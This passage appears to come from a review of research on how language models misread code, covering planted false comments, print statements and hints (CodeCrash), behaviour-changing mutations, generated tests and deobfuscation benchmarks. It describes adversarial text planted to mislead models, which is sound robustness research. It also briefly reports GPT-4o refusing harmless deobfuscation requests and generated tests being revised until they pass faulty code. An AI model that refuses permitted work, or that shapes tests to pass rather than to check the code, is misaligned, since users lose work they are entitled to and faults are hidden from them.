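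Lam and colleagues first convert each program into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, and back into text. This removes existing comments and standardises the layout, producing a clean version that serves as the baseline. They then make one kind of change, run the altered program to confirm that it still works correctly, and ask the model the question.

Some of the changes affect only the program's structure. The researchers replace names with placeholders or rewrite conditions in a roundabout form. For example, `if a != b` might become `if (lambda: a != b)()`. They also insert useless code, including branches that never run and functions that would loop forever if called. A combined version applies all three changes.

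The other changes add false text. For the comments, GPT-4o wrote generic false statements about common parts of a program, such as loops, conditions and assignments, and the researchers chose which to use. The statements had to sound realistic but contradict the code. Another version of each program puts similar messages in print statements.

Hints are more specific. GPT-4o wrote a plausible but wrong hint for a program, and the researchers checked that it was wrong before inserting it at the function's definition or return statement.

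Here is `minimumCost` with one example of each:

```python
def minimumCost(text: str) -> int:
    ans = 0  # The ans variable is initialized but never populated.
    for i in range(1, len(text)):
        if text[i - 1] != text[i]:
            print("This branch does not affect the result.")
            ans += min(i, len(text) - i)
    return ans  # '0011' changes character once, so this returns 1.
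```

The comment on `ans` follows a sample that the researchers gave to GPT-4o. The printed message and the hint are invented for illustration, and CodeCrash tests comments, printed messages and hints separately. The function still returns 2 for `'0011'`. A model that relied on the comment would answer 0, and one that relied on the hint would answer 1.

The comment is easy to refute because a line further down adds to `ans`. The hint is harder, since `'0011'` does change character once. To see that the hint's conclusion is wrong, a reader has to notice that the function adds up distances instead of counting changes.

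### Results without step-by-step work

Lam and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. In the basic test, the models had to answer without writing out any steps. The published version of the paper, *Exposing LLM Fragility to Misleading Natural Language in Code Reasoning*, reports an average drop in accuracy of 23.2%. This appears to be relative to the original score, so a fall from 60% correct to 46% would count as a drop of about 23%.

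In an earlier version of the paper, which has a different title and almost the same average, Lam and colleagues explain how they calculated the average. Half of the weight goes to the combined structural changes, which contain no false text, even though they attribute the drop in the published abstract to models relying too heavily on natural language. Leaving out the structural changes and keeping the other weights in proportion makes little difference, with an average drop of still about 22%.

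The earlier version also breaks the results down by type of change. This table gives the average drop in percentage points:

| Change | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder names | 2.38 | 8.20 | 4.56 |
| Rewritten conditions | 1.47 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| Useless code | 7.99 | 3.89 | 6.46 |
| All three structural changes | 13.17 | 15.50 | 14.04 |
| False comments | 11.98 | 15.96 | 13.47 |
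| False print statements | 12.28 | 14.95 | 13.28 |
| False hints | 7.09 | 17.83 | 11.11 |

False comments alone did about as much damage as all three structural changes together. Placeholder names did much less damage, partly because the CRUXEval functions had no meaningful function names to replace.

Some of the damage from false comments may come from the extra text rather than from what it says. The clean programs contain no comments, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Adding useless code, which gives a rough idea of the effect of clutter, lowered the models' scores on LiveCodeBench by 3.89 points, compared with 15.96 for false comments. This suggests that the content of the comments matters a good deal, but adding the same number of true or irrelevant comments would be a better control.

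The comments were also unusually dense, because the main experiments inserted one at every suitable place. In a separate test on Qwen models, the researchers varied the probability of inserting a comment at each place from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell as the comments became more frequent, and it fell faster in the smaller models. Ordinary code rarely has this many false comments, so we shouldn't expect a single outdated comment to do as much harm. An outdated comment may be more believable, though, because it was usually true once and describes something specific, while a general-purpose statement has to fit any program.

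Hints did far more harm on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval. Lam and colleagues think that models accept a plausible hint as a shortcut, and do so more often when the program is too hard for them to work out. This is somewhat reasonable, because programmers often put sample results in comments, most of those results are correct, and a model that has to answer at once may have no better evidence.

The models differed widely in which kind of text misled them. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7.10 points to false comments and 32.08 to false hints, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34.24 to comments and 12.87 to hints. Models would therefore rank very differently on the two tests. Larger models were generally more resistant than smaller ones in the same family, though the Gemini models were an exception.

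### Why removing comments isn't enough

One remedy is to delete the comments before showing code to a model, which a simple tool can do safely. In CodeCrash, this would restore the clean version exactly and eliminate the 13.47-point loss.

But the false print statements lowered the models' scores by 13.28 points, almost the same amount, and a tool that deletes comments would leave them in place. Deleting print statements as well is riskier because they are part of the program, and printing something may be its whole purpose. Real programs also contain plenty of other text that has to stay, such as error messages and labels for users. In Khatib and colleagues' shopping-cart program, an old printed label misled GPT-4, and deleting comments would not have removed it. Text outside the program matters too, since the way someone frames a code change can sway an automated review.

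Removing comments has the same drawback as replacing names with placeholders, because it discards the true ones along with the false ones. A comment may be the only record of why a value starts at 0 or which customers a discount applies to.

Comments and print statements did nearly equal harm on average, but the gap was larger for some individual models. On CRUXEval, GPT-4o-mini lost 18.67 points to comments and 13.29 to print statements, while Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 8.29 to comments and 16.00 to print statements. For 14 of the 17 models, the format that did more harm on one set of questions also did more harm on the other, so these differences between models look lasting. Deleting comments would help GPT-4o-mini much more than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

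### Working through the code step by step

Models predict a program's output much more accurately when the prompt asks them to work through the code before answering, a method known as chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4o's accuracy on clean programs rose from 68.78% to 91.79%, so many of its errors in the basic test must have come from answering without intermediate steps.

Step-by-step work also made the models more resistant to false text. The published version of CodeCrash puts the average drop at 13.8% with this method, compared with 23.2% without it. The breakdown in the earlier version, again as relative drops, shows that the benefit was uneven:

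| Change | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| All three structural changes | 24.63% | 14.62% |
| False comments | 24.13% | 14.90% |
| False print statements | 23.59% | 19.55% |
| False hints | 19.72% | 6.15% |

The improvement was greatest for hints. A model that can't calculate an answer may use the one in the hint. Going through the loop line by line gives the model its own value, so it has less need for the hint.

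Print statements remained a problem because, as Lam and colleagues observed, models tended to include them in the steps. Print statements run, so a model tracing a program has more reason to include them than to include comments. Once the model has written "This branch does not affect the result" in its own working, it may treat the message as something it has established.

For a few models, print statements caused a larger relative drop in accuracy when the models worked step by step. Gemini 1.5 Flash's drop grew from 32.29% to 42.20%. But its accuracy on clean code also rose so much that it still answered more of the altered questions correctly, about 43% compared with 35% without step-by-step work.

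The researchers also tried simply telling models to disregard the false text. The instruction read, "Please ignore the comments and any other non-code elements in the code snippet." They tested it on LiveCodeBench with three models. This table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of them when the code contained false comments:

| Model and method | Clean code | False comments | False comments, with the instruction |
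|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 64.51 | 45.72 | 45.93 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 94.36 | 87.47 | 89.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 67.78 | 39.74 | 41.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 92.07 | 70.15 | 82.05 |

When the models answered directly, the instruction to ignore the comments did almost nothing. When they worked step by step, it recovered more than half of DeepSeek-V3's loss and about a quarter of GPT-4o's. Deleting comments already judged worthless is better than asking the model to ignore them, because deletion recovers the whole loss.

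A model can write out its steps and still not follow the code. In one case from Lam and colleagues, planted text distracted Qwen2.5-72B partway through its reasoning, and the model then justified the false hint. Its argument might look like careful analysis to a reader who hadn't checked the program.

### Reasoning models and false hints

Reasoning models do this kind of work without a special prompt. Their training leads them to write long intermediate text, in which they often check and revise their results before answering. Lam and colleagues tested three reasoning models from early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and OpenAI's o3-mini, the last at both low and high reasoning effort. The table gives their accuracy on clean LiveCodeBench programs, the points they lost to each kind of false text, and the average number of reasoning tokens they used.

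| Model | Clean accuracy | Comments | Print statements | Hints | Tokens, clean | Tokens, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 98.96% | 12.32 | 3.55 | 19.62 | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.00% | 5.64 | 0.63 | 28.39 | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.79% | 2.71 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 98.96% | 4.59 | 1.88 | 1.04 | 1,518 | 3,713 |

Comments and print statements harmed the reasoning models much less than the ordinary ones. Print statements did almost no harm, the reverse of what happened when ordinary models worked step by step. Lam and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models correctly ignored the printed messages but still tended to treat comments as authoritative.

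The false hints affected some models much more than others. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost about a point of accuracy or less. At high effort, o3-mini answered every question correctly without hints but got more than a quarter wrong with them. With the hints, it also did worse at high effort than at low effort, despite using over ten times as many tokens.

The limit on reasoning length can't explain most of o3-mini's wrong answers. The researchers capped the model at 20,000 tokens, and at least one attempt reached the cap. But if all the wrong answers had come from attempts that reached it, the average would have been above 5,600 tokens, and it was 3,767. Most of the wrong answers therefore came from attempts in which the model either finished its reasoning or ran into some other problem.

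A plausible explanation is that a model that checks its work also checks its result against the hint. When the two disagree, it has to determine which is wrong. In most code, a stated result deserves some trust, so rechecking the calculation is sensible. The extra reasoning only helps if the model's final answer follows the code. Answers from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B nearly always did, though the models used more than twice as many tokens, while answers from o3-mini often didn't. Accuracy figures alone don't show whether o3-mini's wrong answers matched the hints.

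In a few cases, QwQ-32B never settled the disagreement. Lam and colleagues describe one in which it worked out the correct answer, -1, then noticed a comment giving the answer as 12 and tried to find a reading of the program that would produce 12. The earlier version of the paper traces the same failure in stages. The model repeatedly redid its calculation, then tried possibilities one by one, and began inventing explanations. By the end it was producing only "Hmm", more than 12,000 times. The researchers counted expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "perhaps" and found that the running total grew with the square of the reasoning's length, so these expressions were becoming more frequent well before the final breakdown.

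Lam and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". It is rare. QwQ-32B ran past 32,000 tokens on only 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions. Far more often, false hints made the model use extra computation without collapsing.

The case still helps show how false explanations can arise. QwQ-32B understood the program well enough to find the right value early on, but it failed because it gave a sentence in a comment enough weight to reopen a question that the code had already settled. The researchers also document a hint overriding an answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model of this type. If the same thing happens when a model explains code, teaching it to trace programs more accurately won't be enough unless it also learns to rely on the trace over the comment.

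### When false comments raise the score

CodeCrash also includes the reverse task, input prediction, in which the model sees the code and an output and must find an input that produces it. Lam and colleagues ran this test on CRUXEval. False hints lowered scores by a relative 20.04% on average when models answered directly, and the combined structural changes lowered them by 26.63%. But false comments raised scores by 4.16%, and false print statements by 1.08%. The gain from comments was largest for Qwen2.5-7B, at 14.70%.

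A model misled by a false comment can still find a correct input, because many inputs can produce the same output and any of them counts as correct. The comment may lead the model to ignore part of the program and solve an easier problem, whose solution happens to be valid. Suppose `minimumCost` has a false comment that `ans` is never populated, and the question asks for an input that returns 0. A model that believes the comment will conclude that every string returns 0, and may pick `'0000'` because it is simple. That answer is right, since `'0000'` has no neighbouring characters that differ, but the model's account of the function would be completely wrong.

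This example shows the weakness of scoring answers alone, since a model can reach the right value from a false belief. It can happen in both tasks, but input prediction is more vulnerable because it can have several correct answers, while output prediction has only one. A test of explanations would have to ask what the function does with strings such as `'0111'`, where the false belief leads to a wrong answer.

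### Results from newer models

All the models in CodeCrash date from 2024 and early 2025. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) reused CodeCrash's methods on a newer group of models in *TREAT*, an evaluation framework released that October. They took problems from the programming sites GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank, hid the function names, and applied the combined structural changes, false comments, false print statements and false hints. The framework covers 26 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all these changes, performance fell by an average of 14.1%.

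This is smaller than CodeCrash's 23.2%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the problems differ and TREAT includes many reasoning models, which CodeCrash reported separately. TREAT's models also vary widely in ability. On unaltered code-reasoning problems, which include both input and output prediction, GPT-5 scored 97.8% and o4-mini 98.1%, while GPT-4o scored 57.7% and Llama 3.1 8B 28.8%. An average over such different models could hide almost complete resistance in the strongest ones, or a weakness to hints like o3-mini's.

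Neither benchmark includes a model released in 2026. Guzmán Lorenzo found that Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed false comments in readable code, which is encouraging for newer models, but that test was much narrower. A high score on ordinary code does not mean a newer model will resist false hints, since o3-mini answered every clean question correctly and still failed on more than a quarter of the hinted ones.

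## Experiments that change what the code does

Even without misleading names, comments or hints, a model can explain code incorrectly because the code looks almost exactly like something it has seen many times. Researchers test for this with mutations, which change a program's behaviour but keep its names and overall structure.

Khatib and colleagues give this example:

```python
def get_min(self):
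    if not self.heap:
        return None
    return self.heap[0]
```

The method belongs to a heap, a data structure that here keeps its smallest element at the front of a list. The researchers changed `heap[0]` to `heap[-1]`, which in Python means the last element. For the heap [1, 3, 2], the original method returns 1 and the edited one returns 2. GPT-4 gave the same summary for both: "This method returns the smallest element in the heap." After the edit, this summary is correct only when the last element is the smallest, as in a heap with one element.

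In an earlier study, *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs* (2024), Li and Shin changed code so that it no longer matched its human-written description, then tested whether models noticed the mismatch. Khatib and colleagues instead have the model write its own description, which is closer to what programmers ask for.

### How the mutation study worked

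Khatib and colleagues used three types of mutation. A statement mutation removes, duplicates or moves a line. A value mutation changes a constant or a parameter, as in `get_min`. A decision mutation changes an arithmetic or logical operator, such as `==` to `!=`.

The researchers began with 12 Python programs that they had edited after GPT-4 wrote them. Three were single functions, three were single classes, three had several classes, and three had several classes and used multithreading, which lets parts of a program run at the same time. The researchers placed each type of mutation in the first, middle and last third of every program, which gave 27 altered versions per program, or 324 in total.

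GPT-4 received each version in a new session with the same prompt, "Explain the following code snippet in plain English." The temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was 0. Two of the researchers independently compared the summary of each altered program with the summary of the original. They counted a success if they could identify the edit from the two summaries. They agreed on 96.6% of the cases and settled the rest by discussion.

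The researchers compared the summaries by hand, which took a lot of work, because they had reasons to reject both of the automatic methods they considered. Overlap metrics such as BLEU count shared words, and two correct descriptions of the same code can share very few. It is just as serious that descriptions of different behavior can share almost all their words. "Returns the smallest element in the heap" and "returns the last element in the heap" differ only in the word that describes what the mutation changed.

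The other method is to have a model write new code from the summary and then test that code. Khatib and colleagues thought that errors the model made in writing the new code would hide edits as small as a changed comparison. A model might also correct an odd detail that the summary described accurately.

### Results for GPT-4

GPT-4's summaries revealed 126 of the 324 mutations, or 38.9%. The rate fell steeply as the programs became more complex:

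| Type of program | Mutations revealed |
|---|---|
| Single function | 76.5% |
| Single class | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes with multithreading | 17.3% |

The location of the edit made no detectable difference. Its type made none overall either, but in the single-class programs GPT-4's summaries revealed 48% of value mutations and only 19% of decision mutations.

Some of the misses were on textbook algorithms. In a merge sort, the researchers changed the condition `len(arr) > 1` to `len(arr) < 1`, so the code inside it no longer ran for any list that needed sorting. GPT-4 still wrote that the function checks whether the length is greater than 1. Another program contained this function, which follows links from an item to the root of its group:

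```python
def find(parent, i):
    if parent[i] == i:
        return i
    return find(parent, parent[i])
```

The researchers changed `==` to `!=` in the `find` function. If item 1's parent is item 0, and item 0 is the root (its own parent), the original function returns 0 for item 1. The altered version returns 1, and for item 0 it keeps calling itself until Python stops it with an error. GPT-4 described the original behaviour, in which the function calls itself until it reaches the root.

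GPT-4 did catch other edits to the same merge sort. When the researchers changed `len(arr) // 2` to `len(arr) // 3`, it identified the mistake in splitting the list into halves and gave the correct expression.

The decline from 76.5% to 17.3% is large, but complexity may not be the cause. Each category contains only three programs, so one unusual program can shift its category's rate substantially. The more complex programs also seem to have been longer. The median length was 60 lines for the mutations that GPT-4's summaries revealed and 116 for those they didn't.

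### False summaries and brief ones

Summary length affects the failure rate because some failing summaries were true but too short to mention the edited line. Khatib and colleagues scored these together with the false ones and don't report how many there were of each, so their 61.1% failure rate on the synthetic programs is not a rate of false explanations.

Longer programs should produce more explanations that are too brief to mention the edited line. If a model writes about 200 words whatever the length of the program, it has more than three words per line for a 60-line program and fewer than two for a 116-line program. It has to leave out more of the longer program, including most single-line edits. GPT-4 may have understood the multithreaded programs less well than the single functions, but some of the decline would have happened even if it had understood both equally well.

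The two kinds of failure can also be hard to tell apart. The researchers' example of a brief summary comes from another edit to `find`, which changes `return i` to a bare `return`, so the function returns nothing useful for any item. GPT-4 wrote that `find` "recursively finds the root" and that an item which is its own parent is the root. The researchers consider this accurate but too general, since it never mentions a return value. But a programmer who read it would wrongly expect the function to return the root.

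A success doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. When the researchers changed the merge sort's condition to `len(arr) > 2`, GPT-4 wrote that the function checks whether the length is greater than 2. This counted as a success because the original summary had 1 instead. The new summary is accurate, but a programmer, who usually has only one summary to read, might not realise from it that the function leaves [2, 1] unsorted.

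Even one description can expose a bug if it is detailed enough. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) examines which bugs people could recognise from a plain-language account of the code. Of the bugs visible in such an account, 85.9% to 90.5% were easy to judge from the problematic line and a few lines around it. Some bugs stayed hidden, including wrong calls to a software library, which readers could spot only if they knew the library.

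### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on human-written code

GPT-4 had largely written the 12 synthetic programs, which might have made them easier for it to summarise. Khatib and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 50 programs from Less Basic Python Problems, a collection that experienced competitive programmers wrote from scratch or adapted from non-public sources. They made one mutation of each type in each program and gave the 150 mutated programs to both GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. One researcher judged all the summaries.

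| Type of mutation | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 | Missed by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46.0% | 76.0% | 12 of 50 |
| Decision | 44.0% | 88.0% | 6 of 50 |
| Value | 58.0% | 92.0% | 4 of 50 |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% | 22 of 150 |

GPT-4 scored 49.3% on the human-written programs and 38.9% on the synthetic ones, a difference the researchers attribute to the simpler structure of the human-written programs. But most of those programs are single functions, and GPT-4 scored much higher, 76.5%, on the synthetic single functions. It may have done worse on the human-written code because it hadn't written that code, or because the human-written collection was designed to be difficult.

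GPT-5.2 did far better than GPT-4 with the same code, prompt and judge. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) appeared on December 11, 2025, about 25 months after the GPT-4 version in the study. The researchers describe the improvement as 14 months of progress because they wrongly date GPT-5.2 to January 2025.

More than half of GPT-5.2's misses involved statement mutations. A missing or misplaced line may be harder to notice than a wrong constant because the resulting code often contains nothing that looks odd. GPT-4 made the same kind of error on a merge sort missing the line `j += 1`, reporting that the function still increased the index, as merge sort normally does.

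More than 48% of the GPT-5.2 summaries that revealed the edit used wording such as "bug", "incorrect", "should be" or "will crash". This wording is useful to a reviewer, but calling a line incorrect requires some idea of what it should have been. Khatib and colleagues therefore suggest that the model may be recognising departures from familiar algorithms rather than working out what the code does. They add that both models often mentioned the mutation but still described the result as if it were the intended behaviour, so some of the summaries in the 85.3% may contain false claims.

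If GPT-5.2 does rely on familiar patterns, its score may not hold for code without them. A changed discount rate in a company's billing program wouldn't look wrong to anyone who didn't know the company's rules. But there would also be no well-known version of the program for the model to describe by mistake. The researchers expect GPT-5.2 to do worse on large programs with many classes, but they didn't test this.

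### Tests that expect the old behaviour

Programmers also ask models to write tests, and a test contains a small explanation of the code. It specifies an input and the output the program should produce. The program either produces that output or doesn't, so this kind of explanation can't be true but too brief.

Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, used this to run the reverse design on a large scale. They took Java and Python programs from a public collection, made one-line edits that changed the programs' behaviour, and asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write tests for the edited code. Each model worked in a fresh session and never saw the original program.

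One of the programs reads a number n and then n strings, and prints how many different strings it found. The researchers changed its loop from `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)`, so that it ignores the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and gave 10 as the expected output, but the edited program prints 9.

Across all eight models, 23,977 of the 119,163 tests for edited programs failed, or about one in five. More than 99% of the failed tests passed on the original program, even though they ran the part that had changed. Random calculation errors would rarely produce the original program's answer, so this is strong evidence that when the models were wrong, they were usually describing the original program.

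Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models were reproducing patterns from training. That may be so, but the experiment can't distinguish remembering the original program from correctly guessing what the code was meant to do. Code that reads n and then processes n - 1 items looks like a common programming mistake, so a model could infer the intended behaviour and expect 10 without ever having seen this program.

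The average pass rate also fell from 100% to 79% after edits that preserved behaviour, such as adding an empty `else` branch or renaming variables. Wrong expectations there can't come from the old behaviour, since the behaviour didn't change, so the models evidently had other difficulties with altered code.

The prompt asked for tests that would pass on the code provided, so GPT-5.2's test was wrong by that standard. But if a programmer had typed `n - 1` by accident, a failing test that expected 10 would have been the most valuable one in the set.

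### When tests follow the actual behaviour

Other studies found the opposite tendency. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Codestral on correct and faulty versions of code from 24 Java projects. The models had to judge or write assertions, the lines in a test that state the expected result. They were more likely to capture what the code did than what its developers intended. They performed up to 15.40% better when the tests used developers' names instead of automatically generated ones, which suggests that good names help a model work out the intent.

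Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, inserted faults into 145 past changes to three scientific and data software projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the project's existing tests missed. A model then wrote tests from the old code and the faulty new code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and would fail once someone fixed it, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it.

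This result is largely due to the procedure. The model ran each test and revised it for up to six rounds until it passed on the faulty code. Even if the model had first written down the intended result, the failing test would have prompted it to change that expectation. Many real test-writing tools work this way, so the risk is real in practice, but we can learn little from the percentages about how the model would have described the code before running it. Haroon and colleagues gave their models a second attempt only to fix compilation errors in the tests, so their results are closer to a model's first reading of the code.

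The Java results are harder to reconcile with theirs. The models tested on Java were older, and code from working projects may resemble well-known algorithms less closely than short practice problems do. If so, the models would have relied more on the code they were given, because there was less often a standard version they could describe by mistake. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

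### Familiar symbols with new meanings

The mutation studies leave the source of the error unclear. When GPT-4 wrote that the edited `get_min` returns the smallest element, it might have recognised a heap or just expanded the function's name. The researchers kept the original names, so both cues were present.

*Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations in Compilers?* (2025) offers one sign that resemblance matters. It tests models on the forms code takes while a compiler is translating it for a machine. A model could identify a sorting algorithm but miss that it sorted only odd numbers.

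Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They wrote short programs in a simplified version of C and replaced the variable names with random strings, so the names carried no information. Each prompt included the formal rules of the language. In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` subtracted and `-` added, and `x = 5 + 2` set x to 3. In another, symbols from a rarely used ancient script replaced the operators and keywords. The models had to state the final values of the variables, and the table shows how often they were right.

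| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Every model here did better with rare symbols than with familiar ones that had been given new meanings. The models could apply new rules at least some of the time, but the usual meaning of `+` interfered. Working step by step didn't help Llama, presumably because it applied the usual meaning at each step. Misleading names had a similar effect in Face/Off, where they hurt performance more than placeholders did when models had to choose between two descriptions.

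Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the supplied rules almost perfectly on short programs, but on long, computer-generated ones, exchanging the meanings lowered its accuracy from 69% to 39%. Some models' accuracy also depended heavily on how the rules were written. With exchanged meanings, QwQ-32B scored 7% here but 71% when the rules were in a different formal notation.

This is a much harsher test than a mutation because `+` between two whole numbers always adds them in real C programs, so a model would reasonably predict addition. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) extends the method to predicting whether a program will finish or break one of the supplied rules. The open-source coding models in that study also did much worse when the rules changed.

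### Using a description of the intent

A description that wrongly presents what faulty code was meant to do as what it does can still help fix the code. In *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025), a model summarised faulty code and then used its own summary to try to fix it, without seeing the original task. The summaries helped most when they recovered the intended behaviour. Summaries for which the model also looked for errors worked better than general ones, though the gains were modest.

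*On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports that comments generated from faulty code left repair models' performance unchanged or slightly worse. The researchers suggest that such comments document the faulty logic and so reinforce it. They treat this as inherent in generating comments from faulty code, but GPT-4's summaries of mutated programs show that a model may describe the correct algorithm instead. A repair tool that receives only the comment cannot determine whether it describes the faulty logic or the correct algorithm.

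## Tests that run the reconstructed code

When a model is asked to rebuild a program instead of describing it, a computer can check the answer's syntax, run it on test inputs and compare the results with those of the original. Nobody has to decide whether a sentence is false or merely vague, which was hard with GPT-4's summaries of mutated code.

Reconstructed code can pass every test without being easier to read, because a model could return the obfuscated program unchanged. Researchers therefore combine tests with measures of readability, and a program can do well on one and badly on another.

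### Five ways to judge a rebuilt program

A program has valid syntax if the language's parser accepts it. It passes the tests if it gives the right output for a chosen set of inputs, which doesn't prove that it is functionally equivalent to the original. Simplicity measures usually count symbols or branches. Similarity measures compare the rebuilt program's text or structure with the original source.

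Suppose a model receives an obfuscated version of the earlier `average` function, which returns the largest value in a list or 0 if none is positive. The tests use only lists of positive numbers. All four of these answers have valid syntax:

| Rebuilt version | Passes the tests | Equivalent | Simple | Similar to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The obfuscated code, unchanged | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
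| `return max(values)` | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| `return max([0, *values])` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The original loop with `min` instead of `max` | No | No | Yes | Almost identical |

The third version is probably the most useful because it is short and correct for every list of numbers. A similarity measure would rank it below the last version, which is wrong for almost every list. The tests can't distinguish the third version from the second, even though the second returns -1 for [-3, -1] instead of 0.

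### A benchmark of obfuscated JavaScript

In *JsDeObsBench*, Chen, Jin and Lin (2025) applied most of these measures on a large scale. They started with 58,395 JavaScript solutions to programming problems from CodeNet, a public collection. They kept programs of moderate length that passed their tests, then chose one per problem, which left 1,298.

They obfuscated these programs in seven ways. Code compacting removes spaces, line breaks and comments. As described earlier, name obfuscation replaces names and string obfuscation hides text. Dead code injection adds useless code, and control flow flattening rearranges the program's steps, usually around a switch statement. Debug protection interferes with debugging tools, and self-defending code is designed to resist reformatting and renaming. The researchers applied each method alone and also sampled a fifth of the 127 possible combinations,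 producing 36,260 obfuscated programs.

Six models received each program along with one example of successful deobfuscation. The researchers checked the syntax of each answer with a parser, then ran the valid programs on the original's test cases. A program had to pass all of them to count as correct.

To measure simplification, they counted the operators and operands in the code, a total known as its Halstead length:

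simplification = 1 − (length of rebuilt code / length of obfuscated code)

A program cut from 200 symbols to 120 scores 0.4. CodeBLEU measures similarity to the original source by comparing text, syntax and data flow. Both scores cover every answer with valid syntax, including those that fail the tests.

The table gives averages over the seven methods, each applied alone. The last two rows are for conventional rule-based tools. The Mistral model appears as "Mixtral" in the benchmark, but the version listed there is Mistral 7B.

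| Model or tool | Valid syntax | Passes all tests | Simplification | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.99% | 93.42% | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Codestral | 99.00% | 84.16% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 99.06% | 64.25% | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| CodeLlama | 98.65% | 60.09% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.52% | 43.73% | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.21% | 29.95% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| JS-deobfuscator | 100% | 83.96% | 0.02 | 0.49 |
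| Synchrony | 100% | 83.54% | 0.22 | 0.59 |

On average, 97.24% of the models' answers had valid syntax but only 62.60% passed the tests. Mistral's answers were nearly always valid JavaScript, yet more than two-thirds of them failed.

GPT-4o's syntax score is low because it refused some harmless requests to deobfuscate compacted code. In the benchmark's breakdown by method, which seems to exclude these refusals, GPT-4o averages 99.3% for syntax and 96.8% for tests.

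Codestral and the two conventional tools had similar overall pass rates but different patterns of failure. The tools' output passed almost every test except on self-defending code, where only 2 of 1,298 programs passed. Codestral's pass rate ranged from 71% on string obfuscation to 91% on compacted code. An analyst may be able to recognise self-defending code and avoid using the tools on it, but has less warning of when Codestral will fail.

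A tool can pass these tests with almost no simplification of the code, so they need to be paired with a second measure. JS-deobfuscator preserved behaviour in most programs but hardly simplified them, with a simplification score of 0.02.

The models did much worse when the researchers combined methods. With six methods combined, 20.39% of GPT-4o's answers passed the tests, and the other models averaged about 2%. The researchers limited the models' output to 2,048 tokens, so misunderstanding doesn't explain all of these failures. In one case, CodeLlama started copying a long table of helper functions and reached that limit before it finished the program.

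### A valid program with two inputs exchanged

One of CodeLlama's errors is small enough to follow in full. The original program reads three items and prints them in a different order. These are the original line, the obfuscated line and CodeLlama's reconstruction:

```javascript
console.log(line[2] + " " + line[0] + " " + line[1]);

console['log'](HVOrVT['FxcZd'](line[0x2] + '\x20' + line[0x0], '\x20') + line[0x1]);

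console.log(HVOrVT['FxcZd'](line[1] + ' ' + line[0], ' ') + line[2]);
```

JavaScript counts from 0, so the original prints the third item, then the first and the second. In the obfuscated line, `0x2` is another way to write 2, `'\x20'` is a space, and `HVOrVT['FxcZd']` is a helper that adds two values. CodeLlama restored the ordinary notation but swapped the indexes 1 and 2. Chen and colleagues attribute the swap to CodeLlama misreading the obfuscated numbers.

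For the input `4 7 9`, the original prints `9 4 7` and the reconstruction prints `7 4 9`. The reconstructed line is valid and easier to read than the obfuscated one, although it still contains the pointless helper. Someone who had only the reconstruction would have no reason to suspect that the order is wrong.

A prose summary could easily have missed the error, because "prints the three inputs in a different order" is true of both programs. A test exposes the difference, but only with suitable input values. For example, both programs print `7 4 7` when given `4 7 7`.

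### Passing tests without being equivalent

The benchmark's example of a successful reconstruction shows how two programs can agree on ordinary inputs without being equivalent. The program reads a number and prints "Yes" if the sum of its digits is divisible by 9. Here is the original loop, followed by Codestral's, both with new variable names and slightly simplified notation:

```javascript
for (let place = text.length - 1; place >= 0; place--) {
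  const digit = Math.floor(rest / 10 ** place);
  total += digit;
  rest -= digit * 10 ** place;
}

while (rest > 0) {
  total += rest % 10;
  rest = Math.floor(rest / 10);
}
```

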